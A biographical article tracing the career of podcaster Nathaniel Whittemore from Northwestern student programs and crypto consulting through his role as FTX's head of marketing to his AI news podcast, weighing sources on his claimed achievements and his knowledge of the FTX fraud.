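# Nathaniel Whittemore: career from crypto commentary to The AI Daily Brief

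## Work before podcasting: student programs, start-ups and crypto consulting, to 2018

Nathaniel Whittemore, known on air and online as NLW, is an American podcaster and entrepreneur. He hosts The AI Daily Brief, a news podcast, and runs Superintelligent, a company that helps businesses plan their use of AI. His career matters to people who get their AI news from him because he has long explained new technologies to an audience while advising companies on them for a fee.

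Most of what is known about Whittemore's early working life comes from him. The fullest account is a long interview on November 28, 2018, with Peter McCormack, host of the bitcoin podcast What Bitcoin Did, who published it as *Audio interview transcription*. The transcript is rough, and Whittemore was recalling some events from more than ten years earlier. Biographical notes from publishers and conferences supply dates and job titles, though some of the titles overstate his role.

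### Northwestern and the Uganda program

Whittemore studied history at Northwestern University and graduated in 2006, according to AI Engineer's conference speaker profile, *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*. He told McCormack that many more Americans were going abroad to study or volunteer in the years after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when he was a student. A course on the Rwandan genocide made him want to go too. He came to think that nearly all of these well-meaning students, himself included, were useless at making a difference, and that they knew it and found it maddening.

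One of his first projects at the university involved podcasting. In 2005 he was among the early testers of software from Odeo, the company that Twitter later grew out of. He wanted to use the software all over the world, but the plan failed for lack of bandwidth.

Whittemore and Jonathan Marino founded the Center for Global Engagement, which Northwestern University paid for at first and outside funders later supported. According to Idealist's *About The Center for Global Engagement*, it offered undergraduates courses, work abroad and professional training in global development, and was a subcenter of Northwestern's Buffett Center for International and Comparative Studies. An undated HuffPost biography lists programs in Uganda, India, Bolivia, Nicaragua and South Africa.

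The first program was in Uganda, where about 20 students spent a summer living and working with community organizations in teams of five. Whittemore chose that size so that each team would have enough labor over the summer to get something done. The teams worked out their projects with the host organizations rather than being assigned them. He said the students' job was to find out what the organization needed, even if the most useful task was filing paper and not something more exciting, like building a soccer field. He described development work as mostly dull secretarial labor and keeping organizations running, and he wanted the students to see that before they committed to it.

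Before they left, all 20 planned to go into international development after college. When they came back, 11 said they no longer wanted to. Some professors asked Whittemore whether the program had failed. He told them it had succeeded, because those 11 would not waste time and resources on work that did not suit them and might find a better way to be useful. He suggested that one of them could go into advertising and get Coca-Cola to subsidize space on its trucks for refrigerated medicines.

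The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a program that helps students choose a career can succeed by putting some of them off. But the figure is Whittemore's recollection of a single group, and it measures what the students intended to do, not what they did. It also doesn't show whether the Ugandan organizations benefited from the visits, which was the subject of his original complaint.

Northwestern was still running a very similar program years later. Students in its Global Engagement Studies Institute stay with a local family and work on a project that the community has identified, according to Northwestern University's *Global Engagement Studies Institute brings students beyond the classroom*. The institute dates from 2007, and Northwestern University (2015) described it as the largest international studies program on campus. It seems likely to have grown out of Whittemore's center,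 though the similarity alone does not establish who designed it.

### The claim about Northwestern's largest donation

CoinDesk, the crypto news site that later distributed his podcast, makes a bigger claim for the center. Its author biography, *Nathaniel Whittemore*, says his center "helped inspire the largest donation in the school's history."

The donation came from Roberta Buffett Elliott, a 1954 graduate of Northwestern and the sister of the investor Warren Buffett. On January 28, 2015, the university announced that she had given more than $100 million for a new institute of global studies, the largest single gift it had ever received. Northwestern University (2025) has since put the sum at $101 million.

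Neither of two Northwestern University accounts of Roberta Buffett Elliott's gift mentions Whittemore's Center for Global Engagement. In the 2015 announcement, *Roberta Buffett Elliott honored for a new gift*, the university's president, Morton Schapiro, credits a strategic plan that had made globalization one of its four pillars. He also praises the "breathtaking success" of the Buffett Center, on whose work the new institute was to build. The announcement names three people from the Buffett Center whom Schapiro asked to stand for applause, but it does not mention Whittemore. The other account is the Roberta Buffett Institute's official history, *Milestones in International and Global Affairs at Northwestern*.

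The claim has some merit because the Center for Global Engagement belonged to the Buffett Center, so its programs were part of the work that Schapiro was praising. But Elliott's interest predates Whittemore's center. The Buffett Center already owed its name to her generosity, and in 2003, three years before Whittemore graduated, another of her gifts set up a visiting professorship in international studies. His programs may have encouraged a donor who was already committed, but Northwestern's account gives no reason to single them out, and the claim rests on CoinDesk's promotional copy.

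### Change.org, Learn Capital and Partnered

Around 2008, Whittemore was deciding between moving to Britain to study the history of its anti-slavery movement and working for Change.org. He chose Change.org, which took him to Silicon Valley, where he stayed for about a decade.

Ben Rattray launched Change.org, now known for petitions, in February 2007 as a social network for advocacy, and he did not see what petitions could do for it until January 2010, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When Whittemore arrived, it was by his count one of about 40 social networks for good causes. He said the staff knew they had to gather an audience but not yet what they would do with it, so they built a network of blogs on 10 or 11 subjects such as gay rights and climate change. The Chronicle of Philanthropy covered the blogs' launch during the 2008 presidential campaign and named Whittemore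 as the blogger on social entrepreneurship, the use of business methods on social problems. Change.org dropped the blogs in 2010, after they had brought in its first few million users, he said.

HuffPost calls Whittemore the founding editor of Change.org's social entrepreneurship section. This fits the dates better than CoinDesk's description of him as "on the founding team of Change.org", which overstates his role, since his blog began about a year and a half after the site did. The HuffPost biography also calls the section the most read website on its topic, but gives no figures.

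He next became a principal at Learn Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in education companies. He also cofounded Assetmap, a professional networking platform, and wrote on education and business for magazines including Fast Company. Judging by his interview with McCormack, he learned a way of looking at markets from venture capital. He said that investors and brand marketers both step back to see large patterns. Investors then look for a business that will fit the coming trend, while marketers look for a story that goes along with it or pushes against it.

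He spent the second half of his Silicon Valley years at a start-up that he described to McCormack but did not name. The company told corporations the size of Coca-Cola, L'Oréal and Samsung which new technologies deserved their attention. He was only an adviser to the start-up when it went through Y Combinator, which funds and coaches young companies, in the same 2012 class as the crypto exchange Coinbase.

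The company was Partnered, which began as Sponsorfied. A founder's profile on Y Combinator's website puts Sponsorfied in the summer 2012 class, and Xconomy's *The Big Themes at Y Combinator's Summer 2012 Demo Day* (2012) lists Coinbase in the same class. The Next Web's *Sponsorfied rebrands as Partnered, unveils two products* (2013) reported that the company had hired one of its advisers, "Nathaniel Whittemore, a former venture capitalist with LearnCapital", as chief marketing officer. The clients also match, since Advertising Week's *Baldwin Cunningham*, a profile of one of the founders, mentions Coca-Cola and L'Oréal.

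Sponsorfied had matched brands with events that needed sponsors, and VentureBeat reported that it arranged the sponsorship of Y Combinator's demo day. After the name change, it ran a marketplace for sponsorship deals, on which it took a brokerage fee, and sold subscription software for tracking them. It later turned to introducing large companies to start-ups, and raised $1.1 million in total, according to Wellfound's *Partnered Funding Information*.

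Whittemore thought the platform existed mostly in theory. In practice, the staff did hands-on consulting, teaching big companies what looked promising, and in retrospect he thought the business should have been a consultancy from the start. It closed at the end of 2016. He called it "my company" in the interview, although he had joined as an adviser and then become an employee. He sounded surprised at how long he had put up with advising Coca-Cola on whether to use Snapchat.

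### Bitcoin and the consulting business

Whittemore first encountered bitcoin as another novelty to explain to clients. Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, is digital money recorded on a shared ledger by a network of computers, with no bank or government in charge. As early as 2014, Partnered was making private videos for Coca-Cola on whether the company needed to care about bitcoin or its underlying technology. Whittemore suspected that the subject would take up all his attention if he let it, so he kept his distance until Partnered closed.

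He had expected the technology to win him over, but he told McCormack that he was drawn in by the connection with his student work, "thinking about the world and systems that drive power." Given what he had read about atrocities and governments behaving badly, he thought that money no state issues or can seize was profoundly important. He sympathized strongly with bitcoin maximalism, the view that nothing else in crypto is worth anyone's time, but did not hold it himself. He also followed privacy-focused currencies, such as Zcash and Monero, and tools for running organizations without central management. An interest in money outside state control leads easily to what traders call macro (short for macroeconomics), the study of how interest rates, inflation, currencies and government policy move markets. His later podcast, The Breakdown, covered macro alongside crypto.

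From 2017 he worked for himself as a communications consultant. His early clients were conventional companies, including Verizon, which he helped when it was trying to launch a new brand. By late 2018 he worked only for crypto projects, usually at an early stage. Part of his job was to help a company explain why it existed. He said many companies know 50 or 75 percent of the answer but cannot put all of it into words. He then worked out how that purpose related to the "market narrative".

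For Whittemore, a market's narrative was the story that people in it were telling each other at a given moment, together with the mood that went with it. In November 2018, after a year of falling prices, he described the mood as a mixture of skepticism, cynicism, realism and mea culpa. A project launching then could go along with that mood, argue that people ought to feel differently, or look for the minority who already did. Whittemore didn't consider any of these the right choice, but he thought it was a mistake to launch without knowing which one you were making. The idea is useful to a marketer but loose as a description of a market, because he offered no way to measure a narrative. He also admitted that his sense of a quiet, wintry pause in crypto might be partly due to the time of year.

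McCormack, who depended on advertisers, asked him how he handled clients whose projects he doubted. Whittemore said he charged for strategy and writing but never for promotion, turned down outright scams, and decided the rest case by case. He said clients hired him to be harder on them than critics or investors would be. The policy was sensible, but it relied on his own judgment, and by then he was also choosing crypto writing to recommend to his followers each week.

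### His criticism of advertising

Whittemore thought crypto had earned its bad reputation for marketing. In the boom of 2017, hundreds of projects had raised money through initial coin offerings, in which a project sells newly created digital tokens to the public. He said this produced an uncomfortable mix of aggressive marketing and fundraising, because the public was hearing about a vision of the future to invest in and hardly ever about a product to use. He did not blame it all on fraud. A founder who can raise $10 million without giving up any of the company, instead of selling 20 percent of it, will find that hard to refuse, and ordinary people had spent two decades watching technology companies grow without being allowed to invest in them early.

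Whittemore also objected to advertising in general, saying in the interview that "the business model for surveillance, which can be used for ill, is advertising." He drew on an Atlantic article in which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argued that the internet's builders had consciously chosen to fund it with advertising. That choice gave every company with a sensor or a customer file a reason to collect more data. Whittemore's example was Ford, which learns a buyer's income, marital status and credit history when it finances a car, and was considering that data as a future source of business. He also blamed YouTube's recommendation system for spreading flat-earth videos to the viewers most likely to believe them.

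He also acknowledged advertising's benefits, saying it had paid for many things that people would never have bought. The Coca-Cola employees he knew were good people, he said, but their bosses had to answer to shareholders every quarter, so he did not expect advertisers to target people less voluntarily. He thought that change would take government enforcement, public pressure and companies willing to offer an alternative, and he put most of his hope in privacy tools that are easy to use. He said Apple could take a stand on privacy because it makes its money from devices.

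People had suggested more than once that Whittemore start a publication or a media network. He told McCormack that he did not know how one could make enough money to justify outside investment and still keep its integrity.

### Long Reads Sunday

Instead, in 2018, he had started Long Reads Sunday, a weekly selection of essays and threads (chains of linked Twitter posts) about crypto. "Crypto Twitter" was the name for the loose group of investors, programmers, lawyers and hobbyists who argued about the subject there. Whittemore had noticed that much of the best thinking he came across was appearing on Twitter rather than in established news outlets. A thread takes far less time to write than an essay, and a bad idea does its author little harm because it is soon forgotten. Good ideas were being forgotten just as quickly, and he wanted to preserve some of them.

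Whittemore tagged threads and articles during the week, between paid work. On Friday he gathered them, sorted them by importance and checked the accounts of writers he trusted for anything he had missed. He made an outline on Saturday and wrote the piece on Sunday morning. McCormack guessed that the routine took 15 to 20 hours, and Whittemore put it at five to 10. The writing always took longer than he remembered, but he believed readers responded to the piece because it had a narrative and was more than a list of links.

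When there was news, Whittemore often picked someone's reaction to it instead of the report, because he thought reactions better recorded what people felt. He chose crypto Twitter's lawyers and the investor and essayist Nic Carter almost automatically. He also invited unknown writers to send him their work, and said he was most responsive to newcomers with good ideas and few followers.

Whittemore readily agreed with McCormack that Long Reads Sunday directly helped his consulting business. He had to ask every week what people in crypto were thinking about, and the series gave him some data. He trusted clicks in the email edition more than activity on Twitter, which depended a lot on who shared what. Email readers reliably clicked on anything about "generalized mining", which means earning a stake in a network by doing work for it rather than buying its tokens. He took this as a sign that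 people wanted a part in something that existing institutions did not control.

It is harder to say how many people read it. McCormack called it "my crypto newspaper" and said he hardly ever missed an issue, but he was not neutral, because Whittemore had featured his work in it and was a paying supporter of his podcast. By the time of the interview, Whittemore had also tried a live version on YouTube, Long Reads Live, which he hoped to bring back that December.

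## The Breakdown and the job at FTX, 2019 to 2022

### From Crypto Daily 3@3 to The Breakdown

By July 2019 Whittemore was podcasting about crypto nearly every weekday. Play Podcasts' directory page for his podcast, *The Breakdown*, lists 14 episodes between July 9 and July 30, all titled "Crypto Daily 3@3". They ran from 11 to 28 minutes and often covered three subjects, which presumably explains the first "3". He also posted video versions on YouTube and streamed some episodes live. On Mondays he and the crypto news channel BlockTV counted down his five favorite pieces from that week's Long Reads Sunday.

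Politics was part of the show from the start, mostly because of Libra, a digital currency that Facebook had proposed in June. Whittemore covered two days of congressional hearings on it in mid-July. House members repeatedly compared Libra with bitcoin, usually in bitcoin's favor, and he wrote in that day's notes that the day would "go down as one of the most significant in Bitcoin's history."

On July 12 he devoted a special edition to President Donald Trump, who had just tweeted that he was no fan of bitcoin. Whittemore went through the tweet, the reaction on crypto Twitter and the press coverage, which he thought was surprisingly well informed. He then argued that "we need to build our own public story", or a technology that could protect individual freedom might end up defamed and criminalized. He said "we" because he belonged to the movement he was reporting on. The second half of the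 episode was conversation from the live chat, and he asked listeners whether he should cut such segments from future episodes.

The show had been renamed The Breakdown by December 2019, when its feed carried a run of year-end interviews. CoinDesk was also publishing it by then. In the December 18 CoinDesk episode, Whittemore went through Ryan Selkis's list of the year's top crypto narratives and added a few of his own, much as he had once done for consulting clients. The timing fits CoinDesk's plans, as it had set up an audio and podcasts division that year under a new editor, the veteran bitcoin broadcaster Adam B. Levine, according to CoinDesk's *Adam B. Levine*.

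CoinDesk's author page and episode notes don't include the terms of the arrangement, but CoinDesk was probably a distributor and production partner, not Whittemore's employer. In November 2022 it still credited him as the show's writer and producer, alongside two editors, a researcher and an executive producer. He also seems to have kept ownership, because he later sold the show to the crypto media company Blockworks.

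### Format and subjects

In 2020, weekday episodes often opened with "the Brief", a few headlines, followed by a main discussion or an interview. Saturday's episode recapped the week, and Sunday's was Long Reads Sunday, a series that had begun by collecting good ideas from Twitter. By September 2020, the series was also promoting work from his distributor, CoinDesk. The September 27 segment is a reading of a single CoinDesk article about four ways that national and private digital currencies might compete.

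Whittemore spent a lot of time on macroeconomics. His September 26 recap covered a fourth painful week in a row for traditional markets, which he blamed partly on overpriced shares and the return of COVID-19 lockdowns. Four days later he discussed an open letter by Coinbase head Brian Armstrong and concluded that its real purpose was to keep the company out of social and political causes. CoinDesk's notes to *Sorry, Governments, We're Entering the Era of Private Money* list five weekday titles from another week that year, only one of which was plainly about crypto. The others covered the value of the US stock market relative to the economy, the debate over inflation, the unequal gains from rising share prices, and historical parallels for 2020.

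The idea that had drawn him to bitcoin, that people need money no government controls, linked these subjects. In December 2019 he interviewed the bitcoin commentator Marty Bent about Trump's trade war and the protests in Hong Kong, and CoinDesk presented such instability as the reason bitcoin exists. The argument is appealing when governments are borrowing heavily or freezing accounts. It also lets almost any bad news count in bitcoin's favor, yet bitcoin sometimes fell alongside the assets it was supposed to be a refuge from. On September 29, 2020, just after that fourth bad week for stocks, Whittemore reported that bitcoin was recovering from four weeks of losses of its own.

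Crypto companies paid for the advertising. The listing that includes CoinDesk's *A Regulatory Reckoning for the Crypto Industry?* names three sponsors for an October 2020 interview with the fund manager Cathie Wood: the exchange Crypto.com, the lender Nexo, and Elliptic, which sells tools for tracing crypto transactions. Two years earlier, Whittemore had told McCormack that he could not see how a media business would make enough money and keep its integrity. The Breakdown took its money from the industry it covered, a common arrangement in trade media that left his concern unresolved.

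He was also helping Blockworks, another crypto publisher. Its founders, who had known him since 2018, wrote that he became "a pivotal advisor" in 2020, when they decided to build an editorial division. They wrote this when they announced their purchase of his show, so they had reason to be generous. If their description is fair, he was advising a company that was about to compete with CoinDesk for readers while CoinDesk distributed his podcast.

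### Blockfolio and FTX

Whittemore came to FTX in August 2020, when it bought Blockfolio, the popular crypto price-tracking app where he worked. FTX was a crypto exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried had launched the year before, mainly for professional traders, and it wanted Blockfolio's ordinary users. The Block reported in *$150 million deal* (2020) that the two companies were already building a way to trade inside the app.

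FTX paid roughly $84 million for a majority stake in Blockfolio, about 94 percent of it in FTT, a token FTX had created, so the headline price gave a poor idea of the deal. The figures come from financial statements obtained by Bloomberg, which published them only after FTX went bankrupt. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Paid for Blockfolio Deal Mostly in FTT Token It Invented* summarizes Bloomberg's report.

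FTX grew quickly after the purchase. By early 2022 it was the world's second-largest crypto exchange, and investors valued it at $32 billion that February, according to MIT Sloan's *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (2024). FTX reported $1.02 billion in revenue for 2021 and later had more than nine million customer accounts.

Whittemore was head of marketing at FTX by February 2022, when BeInCrypto's *Larry David Finally Agrees to Appear in a Crypto ad for FTX* quoted him under that title. On August 29, 2022, he was a guest on the company's in-house show, The FTX Podcast, in an episode titled *Nathaniel Whittemore Head of Marketing at FTX* (2022). The episode notes say he led on "brand narrative, storytelling and the advertising side of things." They also call The Breakdown the world's largest daily crypto podcast, but give no audience figures.

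Other descriptions make the job sound smaller. The CoinDesk biography beside his November 2022 episode on FTX's collapse still called him an "independent strategy and communications consultant". The same wording appears on his author page with his first items from 2019, so CoinDesk probably never updated it. The hosts of a 2023 interview introduced him as a former "Marketing and Strategy Specialist". FTX's own description is better evidence than either, and Whittemore's show has since used the senior title to establish his expertise. In Blockworks' *Polkadot Courts Controversy with Ad Spend*, he discusses another crypto project's marketing budget as "the former Head of Marketing for FTX."

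### Who designed the advertising

Fortune (2022) reported that FTX spent hundreds of millions of dollars on sports marketing, including $135 million for the naming rights to the Miami Heat's basketball arena. Its best-known commercial ran during the Super Bowl on February 13, 2022. The comedian Larry David, in his first commercial, played a skeptic who dismisses the wheel, the lightbulb and the indoor toilet before turning down FTX.

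"We're not saying crypto is humankind's greatest invention," Whittemore told BeInCrypto, adding that he wanted the ad to make people laugh and did see "radical potential" in crypto. Bankman-Fried said the company should embrace skepticism because many of crypto's biggest advocates had once had serious reservations. The approach matches an option Whittemore had described to McCormack in 2018, which was to go along with the public mood instead of arguing with it. But the joke depended on David being wrong every time, which implied that doubting FTX was as foolish as doubting the lightbulb.

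Years later The Breakdown claimed much more for him. The notes to Blockworks' *What FTX Marketing Was Actually Trying to Accomplish* call him the "former architect" of a marketing push that included stadium naming rights, Super Bowl ads and celebrity campaigns. Several other people have a claim to parts of that work:

| Part of the campaign | Who else receives credit | Source of the credit |
|---|---|---|
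| Miami arena naming rights | Avinash Dabir of FTX | Dan Friedberg, FTX's former chief compliance officer |
| Deals with celebrities such as Tom Brady and Stephen Curry | Dabir | Friedberg |
| Some of the biggest sports and celebrity partnerships | Sina Nader, head of partnerships at FTX US | Blockworks |
| Idea for the Larry David commercial | Andrew Hunter, a creative director at a Dentsu advertising agency | Marketing Brew |
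| Idea for the Larry David commercial | Dabir | Friedberg |

Friedberg gave his version in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit by FTX customers, which Fortune (2023) reported. The customers' amended complaint, *Edwin Garrison, et al. v. Samuel Bankman-Fried, et al* (2023), repeats his version, so it is not independent evidence. Friedberg was also wrong or incomplete on at least one point, because more than a year earlier Marketing Brew (2022) had interviewed Hunter about the pitch that inspired the commercial. Blockworks' *Former FTX exec Sina Nader joins Mysten Labs as head of strategy* credits Nader, but its account is secondhand.

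Whittemore may still have had a large role, since a head of marketing can set a strategy that agencies and dealmakers carry out. FTX's 2022 description of his role, written when the company had no reason to play down his part, covers the Super Bowl advertising but not the negotiation of naming rights or celebrity contracts. The description of him as "architect" of the whole campaign comes from the show itself, and the outside accounts don't support it.

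### His defense of the strategy

The "architect" episode responded to a CoinDesk opinion essay of July 29, 2025, which argued that crypto's biggest weakness was its inability to tell its own story. Whittemore agreed with much of it. He explained the thinking behind FTX's stadium deals and celebrity ads and said they had made sense at the time. He thought they might have improved the public's view of the whole industry, but that FTX's collapse wiped out those gains.

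The second half of that argument has some support. Crypto companies did not run another round of commercials on the US broadcast of the February 2023 Super Bowl, three months after the bankruptcy filing. Fortune (2023) reported that advertisers scrapped planned deals when the news about FTX broke. The one crypto company to return, the exchange Bitbuy, advertised only on the Canadian broadcast and changed its theme from missed opportunities to trust. Fortune compared this with the dot-com boom, when internet companies bought 17 of the 51 commercials in the 2000 Super Bowl and only one came back the next year. That comparison slightly weakens Whittemore's argument. Dot-com advertising mostly disappeared without an equivalent of FTX, so falling prices might have ended crypto's sports spending anyway.

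The strategy is harder to defend as sensible for FTX itself, because some of the money seems to have come from customers. In December 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, alleged that Bankman-Fried and FTX had "furtively" used customers' funds for marketing. The Super Bowl commercial was one of two expenses it cited, according to Front Office Sports' *FTX Accused of Illegally Financing Super Bowl Ad*. If the regulator was right, customers were unknowingly paying to recruit more customers. Whittemore can fairly answer that he judged the campaign by what he knew then, but the harm to those customers still counts against it, and counts more than the industry's lost goodwill.

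### Employer, sponsor and subject

Throughout his time as FTX's head of marketing, Whittemore also hosted The Breakdown, a daily show about the crypto industry, where FTX was one of the most powerful companies. FTX paid him and sponsored the show. Bankman-Fried was trying to influence US crypto regulation, which the show regularly covered, and Whittemore's job was to make the public think well of FTX.

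Whittemore dealt with the conflict by disclosing it. According to CoinDesk's notes to *Sam Bankman Fraud*, his episode on the collapse, he told listeners every day that FTX was a sponsor and that "I also work with FTX." Listeners who heard this could discount what he said about the company. But "work with" is a mild way to describe running a company's marketing. It could as easily mean being a consultant with a dozen clients, which is how CoinDesk described him in its biography. Listeners also couldn't tell from the disclosure whether he had passed over or softened any stories.

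The arrangement was awkward for CoinDesk too, because it was distributing a show by FTX's head of marketing while its newsroom was investigating FTX. On November 2, 2022, CoinDesk reporter Ian Allison published a story on the balance sheet of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which turned out to hold a great deal of FTT, the token used to buy Blockfolio. Customers began to doubt that FTX was sound and rushed to withdraw their money. Schwartz wrote in *CoinDesk ownership Bullish fires top editorial staff amid newsroom controversy* (2024) that CoinDesk was "instrumental in exposing the massive fraud" at FTX. The partnership evidently did not stop the newsroom from publishing, which is the most important test of its independence.

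### The collapse

FTX collapsed in just over a week. Its larger rival Binance agreed to rescue it and then backed out, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The Miami Heat and Miami-Dade County cut ties with it the same day.

Whittemore released *Sam Bankman Fraud* on Monday, November 14. The episode starts before the Alameda story, with the anger in crypto at Bankman-Fried's role in shaping regulation, and continues through the bankruptcy. Much of it is about the staff, many of whom, he said, had used the exchange as a bank, especially outside the United States. When the Binance deal failed, they faced losing their savings as well as their jobs. He was most enraged that Bankman-Fried and the people around him would not even send employees a Slack message to say what to expect. He called their behavior "callous, cruel and utterly devoid of any genuine human consideration," and said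 that they had committed fraud. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried four weeks later, on December 12, and a jury convicted him the following November.

Two days after the episode came out, Cheyenne Ligon of CoinDesk checked part of this account with other former employees in *FTX Employees Were Encouraged to Keep Life Savings in the Now-Bankrupt Exchange* (2022). One, speaking anonymously, agreed that staff had left their pay on the exchange because it was convenient, but others said Bankman-Fried and senior colleagues had encouraged it. A former employee also confirmed an anonymous Twitter account's report that the company had offered staff shares at half price and promised to match purchases up to $250,000. That employee supplied a screenshot of a spreadsheet that appeared to show employees' holdings.

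Whittemore returned to the subject on July 5, 2023, in an hour-long interview with Jesse Genet and Erik Torenberg, *Nathaniel Whittemore on FTX's Downfall* (2023). According to the hosts' outline, he discussed how employees learned of the Binance deal from Bankman-Fried's Twitter account, and how Bankman-Fried had encouraged them to keep their money on FTX. He also discussed the company's human resources, its emergency attempt to raise money, red flags to watch for at other companies, and the influence of effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried supported that aims to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. The hosts also asked what had seemed normal about FTX as a start-up, a useful question because secrecy at the top and a chaotic organization can be signs of fraud but are also common in honest young companies.

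### Whether he knew about the fraud

Whittemore said in November 2022 that he and most of the staff had no idea what was happening to customers' money. Genet and Torenberg went further, writing that he "took no part in the activities that led to FTX's downfall". They offered no evidence for this in their introduction, and as hosts promoting a guest they were not neutral. CoinDesk's reporting gives him more support. It had found that Bankman-Fried's inner circle may have had unusual control over the company, and Whittemore's account resembled those of other former employees. However, they all had an interest in distancing themselves from the fraud, and the other employees could not say what Whittemore himself knew.

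Whittemore's job gives reason to wonder what he knew, because customers' money allegedly paid for marketing, among other things. But a marketing chief could know what a campaign cost without knowing which account the money came from. FTX reported $388 million in income for 2021, so a very large advertising budget would have looked extravagant but possible to someone who believed that figure. The regulator's word "furtively" also suggests that FTX hid the source of the money.

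The court record weakly supports the same conclusion. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried and four other executives, but not Whittemore. The first class action over FTX's promotion, *Garrison v. Bankman-Fried et al* (2022), was filed on November 15, 2022, against Bankman-Fried, the Golden State Warriors and 11 celebrities, including Brady, Curry and David. It did not name Whittemore as a defendant, even though it was about the kind of advertising he led. Lawyers have practical reasons to sue rich celebrities before a marketing executive, so his absence from that case is weak evidence of what he knew. The lack of criminal charges is stronger evidence, because several members of Bankman-Fried's inner circle cooperated with prosecutors.

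## From a crypto podcast to an AI podcast, 2023 to 2026

### Two launches in one month

Five months after FTX went bankrupt, Whittemore started a podcast about AI, The AI Breakdown, while continuing to make The Breakdown. The podcast directory Pod Engine dates the new show's first episode to April 4, 2023. On April 11 he announced The Breakdown Network, a group of shows built around the crypto podcast. It included Bitcoin Builders, a spin-off that CoinDesk introduced as a new member of "The Breakdown" family.

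Two days later, Whittemore gave his crypto listeners a beginner's lesson in AI. *An AI Primer for Bitcoiners* explained generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. CoinDesk was still producing The Breakdown then, but it seems to have stopped distributing the show by the end of the month. Whittemore may have set up the network partly to replace CoinDesk, since it gave him his own brand for several shows just as he was losing his distributor.

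### His reasons for turning to AI

In the primer, Whittemore argued that bitcoiners had a "particularly important vantage point" on AI. CoinDesk's episode notes don't include his reasons, but the argument may have come from the interest in power that had drawn him to bitcoin. People who already worried about governments and banks controlling money had an obvious reason to ask who would control AI. In his description of the AI show, he gives more general reasons for interest in AI: the creativity that new tools had released, the possible disruption of work and industries, and the philosophical questions that advanced AI raises.

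He also had practical reasons. His job at FTX was gone, and the company's collapse had damaged the reputation of the industry he covered. ChatGPT had come out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy filing and drawn enormous attention. In 2018 Whittemore had said that investors look for a business that will fit the coming trend, and a daily AI show in the spring of 2023 fits that description well. These practical reasons don't make his interest in AI any less sincere, and he stayed in crypto for almost three more years, which someone only chasing attention would have had little reason to do.

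### Making two daily shows

Whittemore described his working routine in an interview for AI & I, a podcast from the technology publisher Every. Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (July 31, 2024) says keeping up with AI was his full-time job. He also ran Superintelligent, his AI training company, and still hosted a daily crypto show.

He gathered news by bookmarking posts on X, formerly Twitter, and by using Google News and Feedly, which collects new articles from sites the user chooses. He used Perplexity, an AI search engine that links to its sources, for research. The bookmarking resembled the tagging he had done for Long Reads Sunday, except that he now had to sort the bookmarks every day. He told Every that improving one's own processes was still one of the most underrated uses of AI.

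Whittemore was making roughly 12 episodes a week, not counting Bitcoin Builders. Blockworks counted six episodes of The Breakdown a week, and the Apple Podcasts page for *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)* showed 557 episodes by January 2025, or about six a week since the show launched. At the pace of Long Reads Sunday, 12 episodes would have taken at least 60 hours a week, though talking is quicker than writing and he had better tools by then. Such a schedule leaves very little time for original reporting. It suits a host who selects and interprets what other people have published, as he had done since 2018.

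### The sale to Blockworks

In May 2024 Blockworks bought The Breakdown, along with its YouTube channel, its newsletter and Bitcoin Builders. Axios' *Crypto media company Blockworks acquires The Breakdown* reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. A year earlier Blockworks had raised its first outside investment, $12 million at a $135 million valuation, so it probably could not have paid a very large sum in cash.

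Until then, Blockworks had created all its podcasts itself. Axios reported that its new strategy was to invest in shows it could build into larger brands, adding newsletters and events for different audiences. Blockworks earned money from advertising, events and research subscriptions. A daily show gave it more advertising to sell and a place to promote its events and research subscriptions.

Whittemore stayed on as host. Blockworks planned to make The Breakdown its flagship daily podcast and Bitcoin Builders its flagship bitcoin podcast. Blockworks' founders called The Breakdown the most trusted daily podcast in the industry, but as buyers they had an interest in praising it, and they gave no listening figures.

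Whittemore sold his older business to Blockworks but kept the AI show, which was growing. Blockworks did not include the show in its list of what it had bought. In January 2025, eight months after the sale, Apple's page still listed Whittemore as the copyright holder and grouped the show under The Breakdown Network.

### A new name for the AI show

The AI Breakdown became The AI Daily Brief at about the time of the sale. A speaker page for CoinDesk's conference in May 2024 uses the old name, and Every used the new one on July 31. Podcast directories kept "Formerly The AI Breakdown" in the title for months so that listeners could find the show. The subtitle also changed, from "Daily Artificial Intelligence News and Discussions" in a review by Amazon Music's editors to "News and Analysis" in Whittemore's listing there under the new name.

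Whittemore doesn't explain the name change in his public descriptions of the show. The sale is the most likely reason, because another company now owned The Breakdown and was about to spend money promoting that name. Two daily podcasts with the same host and nearly the same title would have confused listeners and advertisers, and might have caused trademark trouble. The new name is also a plainer description of the show, and it echoes "the Brief", the headlines segment on The Breakdown.

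### Leaving The Breakdown

In 2025 Blockworks renamed its daily newsletter The Breakdown, after the podcast. Axios had described this strategy of turning a podcast into a wider brand a year earlier. Blockworks' *The Breakdown just got bigger* promised readers the same coverage of crypto and macro, and said the podcast was entering a new era with "fresh perspectives and potential new voices". In retrospect this looks like the first public hint that Whittemore might leave.

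Whittemore left The Breakdown in early 2026. *NLW's Last Breakdown* reviews the biggest story from each year of the podcast, through crypto's collapse, rebuilding and gradual acceptance. It starts with 2018, before the daily episodes, so he was presumably counting Long Reads Sunday as part of the show. In his farewell note, he wrote that the story of "power, money, and incentives is far from over", but he gave no reason for leaving. Lack of time is the obvious guess, since he had been making two daily shows for nearly three years. His company also worked in AI, not crypto.

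David Canellis succeeded him. In *Why I'm Hosting The Breakdown*, a 22-minute episode dated March 17, 2026, Canellis (2026) described his start in crypto and his move from trading to journalism. He spent roughly the last eight minutes on AI, autonomy and what might come next, so the new host also discussed the subject that had drawn Whittemore away. The format seems to have changed more than the subject matter. Canellis spoke of a new "season", and the teaser for *The Breakdown with David Canellis* advertises a "deep dive" into the industry's systems, incentives and power structures, neither of which suggests a daily news program.

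### The format of The AI Daily Brief

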